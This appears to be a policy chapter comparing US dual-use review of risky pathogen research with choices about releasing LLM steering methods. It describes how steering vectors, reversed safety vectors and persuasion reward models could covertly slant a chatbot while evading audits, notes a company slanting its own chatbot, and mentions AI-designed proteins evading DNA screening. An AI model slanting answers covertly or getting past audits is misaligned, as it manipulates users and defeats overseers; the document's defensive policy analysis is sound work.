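The NSABB met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that ferrets infected with the altered virus through the air had not died. Board members had also heard new arguments that the results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

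The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included. The requested restrictions delayed the papers by about six months but did not permanently withhold any of their content.

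The NSABB became involved only after the experiments were finished, journal reviewers had copies of the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. After this dispute, US officials concentrated on reviewing such projects before they started.

### Review moves to the start of research

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) came out in the same week as the NSABB's second vote. It introduced regular review of federally funded research that used any of 15 listed dangerous pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce any of seven listed effects. At first, the funding agencies did the reviewing. In 2014, a companion policy extended this duty to universities and other institutions that received the funding (Federal Register, 2014).

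Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the freeze in December 2017 and began requiring a special review for research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

By then, several sets of rules overlapped. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* distinguishes binding requirements from advisory guidelines and notes that some rules applied only to certain agents or only to federally funded work. A researcher could therefore do a worrying experiment without mandatory federal review.

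The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the main policies into one. It covered more agents than the 2012 list and put research that might create pandemic pathogens in a separate category with more oversight. It offered only voluntary guidance for purely computational work. The policy gave institutions a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

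### The rule in force now

One day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which directed officials to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Universities had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

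The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also forbids funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. It replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies.

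The new policy covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, and has no list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a change in focus from a limited list to the potential consequences of the research.

The government decides how to treat a project by asking whether it could produce one of the seven outcomes in the table, and whether the result could seriously damage society, for example by causing so many hospital admissions that the health system stops working properly. The damage can also come from an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that causes harm when it spreads.

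If the answer to both is yes, the government will not fund a project that seeks the outcome, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. A project with only a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, in the view of relevant experts, can still receive money after an independent review. The policy does not specify where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk, although that threshold determines whether a project is reviewed or refused funding.

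### How a project goes through review

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants federal money for a study that might make a virus spread more easily. Under the 2026 policy, the review works as follows:

1. Before applying, the virologist assesses the project and states in writing whether it is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might be, the virologist and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits.
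3. If a federal agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must change the experiments so that they don't become dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single national review body examines the documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can review urgent projects in 30.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan.

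If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. Repeated assessment matters because researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce.

The government can withdraw current funding from both the researcher and the university and bar them from federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant agreements will also make compliance "material" to payment, which makes it easier to sue a recipient for lying under the False Claims Act. The national review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers deny that their work is covered.

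The rules for publication are much weaker. The risk plan can include informing a journal before submission or limiting what the researchers share, and the agency can make such measures a condition of funding. If a journal asks, the researchers must describe their precautions. But the policy places no obligations on editors and suggests only that they "could consider" a stricter review than usual.

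In autumn 2026, the ban and the earlier suspension applied, but the new review, through which a borderline project could win approval, was not yet fully in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the national body and 120 days to issue guidance, and keeps flagged projects paused until NIH's requirements are in place. The policy itself gives 120 days for the guidance in one section and 180 in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for guidance.

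### Journals rarely hold papers back

In 2003, editors of leading journals agreed that they would sometimes have to change or reject a paper because its potential harm outweighed its benefits. They have seldom done so. In a 2011 survey by the bioethicist David Resnik and two colleagues, fewer than one in ten of the 155 biomedical journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use research, and only about 6% said they had reviewed any such research in the previous five years.

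One of the few cases of withholding came in 2013, when researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their findings without the gene sequence because nobody had yet shown that a treatment worked. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence is now public. This approach was practical because the sequence was a small, separate part of the paper and the need for secrecy could end once a treatment was shown to work.

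These numbers don't show whether journals are too lenient. Editors may reject few papers because few are dangerous, because researchers choose not to write up dangerous work, or because editors fail to recognise the danger. Nobody knows what would have happened if editors had rejected more. No attack is known to have been based on the H5N1 papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, since very few people would have both the ability and the wish to carry one out.

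Journals are also losing some of their power to withhold research. Many biologists now post a preprint, a public draft, before a journal has reviewed their work, so a later rejection doesn't keep the work from the public.

### Reviews that miss projects and reviews that stop too many

The 2012 list included no coronaviruses, so its rules would not have covered research on the virus that causes COVID-19. In 2022, Boston University scientists caused alarm by combining parts of two strains of this virus and testing the result on mice. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) describes how NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission. The new strain was less lethal to the mice than the original, but the case exposed disagreement about which experiments needed federal review.

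Privately funded research can also fall outside the system. In 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed to be extinct in nature. The journal's dual-use committee decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, though critics disagreed. US funding rules did not apply to the project, which an American company had paid for. The 2026 policy still relies on federal funding, and officials acknowledge that they need new legislation to stop such research everywhere in the country.

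Other critics think the rules stop or delay too much research. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and places substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. The 2026 policy covers still more agents. ASM, an American association of microbiologists, warns that the 2026 policy's broad categories could obstruct research on infectious diseases and the response to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safer facilities and training instead.

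The projects that officials paused in 2025 support some of this criticism. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so these projects are an odd target for a rule meant to prevent catastrophic outbreaks. Officials also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

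Even supporters of stricter control find the policy's wording unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for more oversight, as saying the policy could turn out "too permissive" or "too restrictive". A scientist who risks a five-year funding ban may abandon a harmless project because nobody can say in advance whether it is allowed.

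Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity, but complained to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the public would learn little about the research under review. The executive order called for a public source of information on the affected projects. The 2026 policy provides for a yearly public report on the national body's recommendations that leaves out sensitive material. Without details of individual decisions, outsiders can't judge whether reviewers are consistent.

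### Gated access to a study of DNA screening

Researchers can publish their findings while limiting access to the riskiest details. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 did this with its riskiest data and code. It concerned companies that make DNA to order, which screen customers' orders to stop people from simply buying the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains the weakness that the study examined. Screening software has often looked for similarity to known hazardous sequences, so it can miss proteins that AI tools design to have a similar function but a very different sequence. In the same way, a plagiarism checker can miss a copied essay if the student has rewritten every sentence.

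Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, led by researchers at Microsoft, used openly available AI tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Screening software missed many of the designs. The team worked privately with screening providers to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to keep their function.

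They published after the updates were in use, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before describing it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive material. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want it. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by risk, and approved users sign agreements that can include a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material that stops being dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

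This solves the practical problem that defeated the H5N1 compromise in 2012, when nobody had a system for vetting readers. It also suited this study particularly well, because the people who most needed the details were a small group of screening specialists, and other readers could understand the weakness without those details.

Limiting access to the results makes misuse slower and harder but doesn't prevent it, because someone could still repeat the work with the design tools, which were already public. Such openness is common in the field. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

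Excluding dangerous material from an open model's training data has similar limits. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later fine-tuned the model on data from 110 such viruses and partly restored the missing ability.

### What the system relies on

The American system depends on several features of biology that steering methods may not share. For most of its history, it started with a short list of agents. A researcher could check the 15 names in a minute, and most biologists never needed a review. The 2026 policy gave up this advantage to cover new threats, and every federally funded institution must now assess all its life-science research against seven broad outcomes.

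Much American biology depends on federal grants, so the government can change what a whole university does by threatening to cut them off for five years. Its leverage is weaker over companies, wealthy donors and foreign laboratories. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, with a warning that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

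The system also relies on information being hard to turn into a working biological agent. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a paper. In a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not make novices significantly better at completing laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers argue that the practical barrier is lower than it seems, because newer models can explain laboratory work much better.

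Software has no such barrier. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers reversed the goal of an AI drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The change took hours and resembles reversing the sign of a steering vector. But the model produced only designs, and someone would still have had to make the substances.

Even after a dangerous paper is public, the government can also make it harder to turn a design into a physical agent by controlling where researchers buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. By July 2027, under NIH rules listed by Harvard Medical School, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. By October 2027, they must also buy machines for making DNA in their own laboratories only from such suppliers.

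Finally, the possible harm is physical and very severe. A pandemic could kill millions of people, which makes it easier to justify delaying useful research to prevent an unlikely accident or attack. Reviewers with different politics may disagree about how likely an altered virus is to escape, but they can agree on what they are trying to prevent, because hardly anyone disputes that a deadly epidemic would be harmful.

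## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

Steering methods have no equivalent of the review that American agencies now require for risky virus experiments. The team that builds a method usually decides alone what to publish. It can borrow some useful habits from biology, but several of biology's rules depend on conditions that software doesn't meet.

### Where the comparison with biology holds and where it fails

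Both fields produce knowledge that can protect people or harm them. Research on how bird flu spreads can help health officials or attackers, and code that lowers a model's toxicity may also raise it.

In both biology and steering research, the riskiest part of a project is often small and easy to remove. A journal could publish a paper on a new botulinum toxin without the gene sequence, and a steering team can publish a paper without the finished vector. Projects in both fields also produce unexpected results. When Chang and colleagues trained a chatbot on truthful arguments for harmless claims, it argued for conspiracy theories more often. Biology's practice of reassessing a project as results come in would therefore suit steering research.

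The table shows where the comparison is weaker.

| What biology's rules rely on | Life sciences | Steering methods |
|---|---|---|
| A way to pick out risky projects | A short list of agents until 2026, now seven broad outcomes | No list, because the same code works for many attributes |
| Power over researchers | Federal grants | Little, because many developers work for companies |
| A hard step between the paper and the harm | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | A downloaded model and often a single GPU |
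| Control after publication | Suppliers can screen orders for DNA | Nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| Agreement about the harm | Hardly anyone disputes that an epidemic is harmful | People disagree about which answers are slanted |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that private companies pay for much of the work on generative AI, and that conditions on government grants would not reach this work. Four steering papers from 2026 illustrate the problem. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), who wrote *Steering Without Breaking*, all work for Amazon. Six of the eight people on Eshraghi's team work for the investment company Vanguard. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges mostly European public funding. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) had support from both a US federal science agency and a company.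 Of these four teams, only Ogasawara's would clearly fall under a rule tied to US federal grants.

How much delay is reasonable depends on how severe the harm could be. The threat of a pandemic can justify holding back useful results. In the earlier example of an outside propagandist, releasing a steering method moved average opinion by only about 0.0001 points, which would not justify a long delay to research that makes models safer.

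### The biological categories rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis took the seven categories that American biosecurity advisers adopted in 2007 and rewrote them for language models. The table shortens their versions and applies them to the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer.

| Biological category | Version for language models | Does the warmth vector fit? |
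|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps with malicious work, such as persuasive disinformation | Unknown, because the results on persuasion are unpublished |
| Disrupts immunity | Outpaces countermeasures such as fact-checking and watermarks | Partly, because a warm tone gives fact-checkers nothing to check |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Makes a system's behaviour unpredictable or undetectable | Yes, because it does not appear in the system prompt |
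| Spreads more easily | Hides malicious intent, or produces harmful text too fast for people to control | No |
| Infects more kinds of host | Costs so little that more people can misuse it | Yes, if someone publishes the finished vector |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people depend on AI and erodes trust in information | Yes, because people relied more on warm chatbots than on cold ones |
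| Creates a new agent | Leads to new kinds of harm | Arguably |

The vector fits at least three categories, and in biology fitting one is enough to raise concern. But a system prompt that tells a chatbot to be affectionate would fit almost as many. The biological categories describe what a particular experiment might produce, but most of the rewritten ones describe what language models can do in general. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that all research on large language models belongs under dual-use review. They don't want to prohibit the research, and they value the dual-use label partly because it would make politicians take the technology seriously. A developer deciding what to release needs a narrower test that some projects would pass.

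They also describe how vague wording weakened the rules in biology. Guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen kinds of damage, which suited lawyers better than laboratories. A more practical list for steering would keep biology's focus on outcomes but choose ones that a team can measure. A method would need extra review if tests showed that it could do any of the following:

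- persuade people more effectively than the best available prompt
- keep a chatbot slanted after the user asks it to stop
- suppress one subject and leave the model's other answers intact
- slant a chatbot's answers without failing a standard audit
- let someone who can't program do any of these things

Kirk's vector would probably need review for its resistance to users' instructions. A politeness vector made by subtracting two averages probably would not.

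Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend testing models for intentional abuse, having independent testers try to make them misbehave, and publishing the results with each model. These steps would work for steering methods. Their proposal for watermarks, hidden patterns that identify machine-written text, would help less. A person talking to a slanted chatbot already knows it is a machine, and a propagandist who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

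### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a result causes more misuse than it prevents. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, so their framework can't settle a release decision on its own.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they don't read research or can't apply it. Defenders benefit most if they didn't already know about the weakness, if many people will work on a solution, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

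The attackers who gain most from a release are those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A company like xAI is above the zone for most steering methods, since its engineers could develop them unaided. CopyCop, the Russian network that had trouble with ready-made models, is probably below the zone for a paper full of equations but inside it for a finished partisan model. A political consultancy with two or three programmers might be inside it for both.

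Publishing a software bug usually makes sense because the company can often fix it within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Persuasion is more like the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. A persuasive chatbot exploits people's willingness to change their minds when given relevant facts, and people need that willingness to learn from a teacher or a newspaper.

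A warning is the closest thing to a remedy, but even the strongest one in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment left most of the persuasive effect in place. That warning also named the side the chatbot supposedly favoured, which is possible only if someone has detected the slant.

Detection could compensate for this, but attackers can use detectors too. The developers of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news for research, used their detector to remove the articles it recognised. The detector was less accurate on the remaining articles unless they trained it on many of them. The owner of a slanted chatbot could likewise run a public slant test on every answer and show users only the answers that pass.

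Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Whether this is true of steering research depends on the attacker. Publication may show auditors what to look for in a company's chatbot. But moderately skilled outsiders gain the most from publication, and auditors usually can't inspect their models. Another paper warning that people can reverse steering vectors would help defenders little, since this misuse is already obvious.

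Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument, often made by researchers, that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Considering the whole field addresses the problem of ten small releases that together double what a propagandist can do. But a team that holds back alone loses credit and protects nobody if its rivals publish, so the principle works only if conferences or groups of laboratories adopt it together.

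### The options and the case for each

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) divide a release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that few AI teams publish everything others would need to repeat their work easily, even when nobody is worried about misuse. A partial release would therefore not be a radical change.

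Full publication lets other scientists check the results, and lets auditors and small companies use the method. Restricting publication can be politically harmful, because secrecy may give a few wealthy laboratories and countries disproportionate control over AI. This concern applies especially to steering, since the owners of large chatbots could continue to use methods that everyone else had agreed to withhold. The case for full publication is strongest when anything harmful the method can do can be done equally well with a prompt.

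A team can also publish a detector with the method. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra effort into defensive tools and releasing them more freely than the rest of the work. People who can read a model's activations can use the steering vector itself as a detector. Journalists would need something else, such as pairs of mirrored questions. The team could publish some of the pairs and give the others only to auditors, so that a chatbot's owner can't prepare for all of them.

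Gated access works best when only a few people need the material, as with the DNA-screening companies in the 2025 *Science* study. Someone has to check the applicants and pay for the checking. Judging applicants is harder for material on political slant than for material on biology. A government that wants to punish a chatbot for criticising it might apply as an auditor of bias, and the gatekeeper would have to decide whether that was legitimate. A single approved user can also defeat the restriction by leaking a file.

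The least disruptive restriction is to publish the method but withhold finished artefacts, such as a steering vector or a slanted model. Readers can still understand and test the method. Skilled misusers can rebuild what is missing, so this mainly stops people who depend on ready-made tools, such as those behind CopyCop.

### What a delay can achieve

Delaying a release helps only if defenders can use the time well. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible news stories. It withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

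Critics called the decision futile or accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. Grover's developers published its code, gave the weights of the larger models to researchers who asked by email, and made those weights public several months later.

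OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, after a nine-month delay. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but no one could distribute a fix, because no software update could enable readers to recognise machine-written text.

Cryptography provides a current contrast. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. This gives defenders time to switch to newer standards, which already exist and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first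 half of 2027.

Anthropic had made a different choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

People can't switch to a new way of reasoning to protect themselves against a steering method, so a team that delays publishing one should decide in advance what it is waiting for. For example, auditors could use a few months to record how popular chatbots answer political questions, as a baseline for later tests. After that, the team would need another reason to keep waiting.

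### What steering papers write about misuse

All four 2026 steering papers discuss misuse, but their releases differ. Zhou and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which write by refining all the words in a text together. They warn that someone with access to a model's internals could make its output biased or deceptive while keeping it fluent, "in ways simple prompting cannot". They therefore release no models, datasets or steering tools aimed at harmful attributes.

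Their own results support only part of this warning. They steered sentiment, topic and style in the model DREAM. Classifiers detected the intended attribute with 98.8% confidence on average, compared with 54.1% when the researchers prompted the model instead. But an automatic judge rated the steered text 2.2 out of 5 for fluency and the prompted text 3.6.

Ogasawara and colleagues write that steering could manipulate output in ways that users find hard to detect, and that better control doesn't necessarily make a model safer. They still published their full code. Their method separates attributes that tend to change together, such as warmth and sycophancy. In one test, steering against sycophancy cut the model's warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding an ordinary warmth vector raised the score only to 30. Separating the two directions first raised it to 42 or 43, with no more sycophancy than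 the ordinary combination produced.

Steering one trait separately from others is useful for a therapy chatbot that should be kind without agreeing to everything. It might also let an operator add a political slant while keeping the tone users are used to, which would make the slant harder to notice.

Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to suppress, emphasise or disguise content. They plan to release their code for non-commercial research only. Such a licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but a covert propaganda network would ignore it. Eshraghi and colleagues print examples of toxic output but leave out those with slurs against particular groups, because the scientific value would not justify the harm.

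None of the four statements includes a measurement of how well the method would work for the misuse it describes. Researchers have found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of impact statements from NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference. It found that most authors discussed impact superficially and emphasised the benefits. In interviews from 2023, computer scientists agreed that they should consider unintended consequences but said they rarely did, partly because academic culture rewards speed. The 2026 guidelines for ICML, another large conference, even include a sentence that authors can use when the implications of their work are "well established".

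The four steering statements are more specific than that standard sentence, so such statements may have improved since 2020. But a frank warning doesn't ensure a cautious release. Ogasawara's team gave one and still made its code public. Conferences would learn more if they asked for test results instead of a general discussion. A steering team could report how far its method shifts politeness and how far it shifts partisan slant, and compare both with the shifts a prompt produces.

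### Four release decisions

Different parts of a release help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a scientific insight to matter most to skilled groups that narrowly missed discovering it. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. The table applies this to four possible outputs of a steering project.

| Item | Who gains most | What to make public | What to restrict |
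|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with the formula | Skilled developers and auditors | Everything, immediately | Nothing |
| General code for making vectors | People with basic programming skills | The code, harmless examples and test results | Nothing, unless the tests show a clear advantage over prompts |
| Ready-made partisan vector | People who can run a model but can't make a vector | Test results | The vector, for auditors and reviewers only |
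| Persuasion reward model and its data | Anyone who wants to make a chatbot more persuasive | Findings and summary figures | The model and conversations, for vetted researchers only |

The decision to publish the formula is the easiest one. The basic version, h′ = h + αv, has been public since 2023, and a new paper usually changes only how to find the vector or set its strength. Without those details, other scientists couldn't check the results. A method that removed one subject from a model's answers and left the rest intact would deserve more thought because of its value to censors. In that case, the team should ask outside reviewers for advice before posting the paper, since nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

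Releasing general code makes more difference than releasing a formula because code can replace expert judgement, as Davarmanesh and colleagues' automatic choice of token did. But code for earlier methods is already public, so a new release adds only the improvement over them. The developers should test the code on old political disputes and publish the scores. They should also include the function auditors need, which uses a vector to detect an attribute. If the steered model is clearly more persuasive than a prompted one, the developers have a reason to delay the release while auditors record the chatbots' current answers.

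A partisan vector for Llama 3.1 8B can consist of only 4,096 numbers, few enough to paste into an email. Someone unable to make it could use it immediately. Its legitimate uses are limited, because an auditor who searches for this vector may miss one made from different examples. Withholding it hinders research little, since other teams can make their own by following the paper. An auditor who wants to test a detection tool can ask for a copy.

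Developers should also check a vector made for safety before they release it, especially if they trained it in both directions, as Kirk and colleagues did. They should run it at negative strengths and read the outputs. If the reversed vector produces fluent abuse or manipulation that a prompt can't, they should treat it like the partisan vector.

The reward model is the item most worth protecting. It works on finished text, so an operator doesn't need access to a chatbot's activations. In Hackenburg's study, it made two Llama models about a third more persuasive.

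It would also be expensive to reproduce. At the £1.80 per conversation worked out earlier from Kirk and colleagues' rate of pay, its 56,283 training conversations would cost about:

56,283 × £1.80 ≈ £101,000

The propagandist in the earlier example had only $100,000 in total, and so could not have built the reward model. Suppose instead that its developers publish it and that setting it up costs $2,000. The chatbot writes twelve possible replies at each turn, which raises the computing cost from $0.02 to about $0.24 per conversation, so the operator can afford 43,750 conversations. If the immediate effect rises by a third, from 3.5 to about 4.6 points, and 40% of it lasts, the result is:

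43,750 × 4.6 × 0.40 = 80,500 person-points

This is 16% more than the 69,200 person-points from a plain prompt, and twice the uplift in the example with a steering vector. The calculation assumes that the operator's chatbot would show the same gain as the Llama experiments.

The training data needs as much protection as the model. Hackenburg's reward model was a customised version of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps, so the researchers could not have posted it for download. But anyone with the conversations used to train it could try to build a similar model by starting from an open-weight model. The conversations also contain people's political views, which is a separate reason to restrict them.

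Defenders can use a reward model to check, for example, whether a new chatbot has become more persuasive. An online service that scores any text would let them do this without downloading the model. However, a propagandist could send the service twelve replies and use the one with the highest score. The service should accept only vetted users and report only average scores for large batches of text, which are enough for an audit but don't show which reply scored highest.

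### Duties for the companies that run chatbots

Publication norms can't stop a company from slanting its own chatbot, as xAI did with Grok. Norms that keep tools from outsiders may even increase the company's advantage. Protecting people from manipulation by companies requires duties that apply when a company runs a model, whatever researchers have published.

The simplest rule would require a company to disclose its chatbot's system prompt, but this would miss fine-tuning and steering vectors. A fuller rule would require the company to keep a dated record of everything that changes the chatbot's answers, including vectors, filters and further training. A dishonest company could leave things out, so someone would have to check the record against the deployed system.

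Ball and Hackemann propose giving independent auditors the policies, data and model internals that companies now keep private. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this. But they acknowledge that some companies are not subject to such laws, and that sometimes the state itself wants the model to be slanted. For those cases, they want public tests that can be run without the company's cooperation. Existing tests mostly cover one country's politics or a single left-right scale, so they ask for tests that cover more countries and also measure authoritarian leanings.

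An audit helps users only if they have another chatbot to switch to. Ball and Hackemann therefore want more competition. They compare chatbots to newspapers, none of which is perfectly neutral, and argue that having several to choose from protects people better. But a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, dominate the market. People may also choose the chatbot that shares their politics, and competition would then produce many slanted chatbots with loyal audiences. Open-weight models make it easier for new companies to compete, but they also give outside propagandists the tools they need.

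The EU has gone further and banned some manipulation. The AI Act's ban took effect in February 2025 and covers companies that sell or use manipulative systems. It applies to techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it requires significant harm. A companion chatbot that pressured a vulnerable user into spending their savings might meet this standard. A chatbot that moved millions of people's opinions on taxation by three points each probably would not, because a regulator would struggle to show significant harm to any of them.

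Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to divide responsibility among everyone who contributes to a system, including the model's designers, the company that offers the system and the people who use it. They argue that researchers should not answer for everything that others do with their work. Developers of steering methods can reasonably be expected to test for misuse and choose carefully what to release. The company that runs a steered chatbot chooses the attribute, the steering strength and the audience, so it should have to tell users what it has changed.
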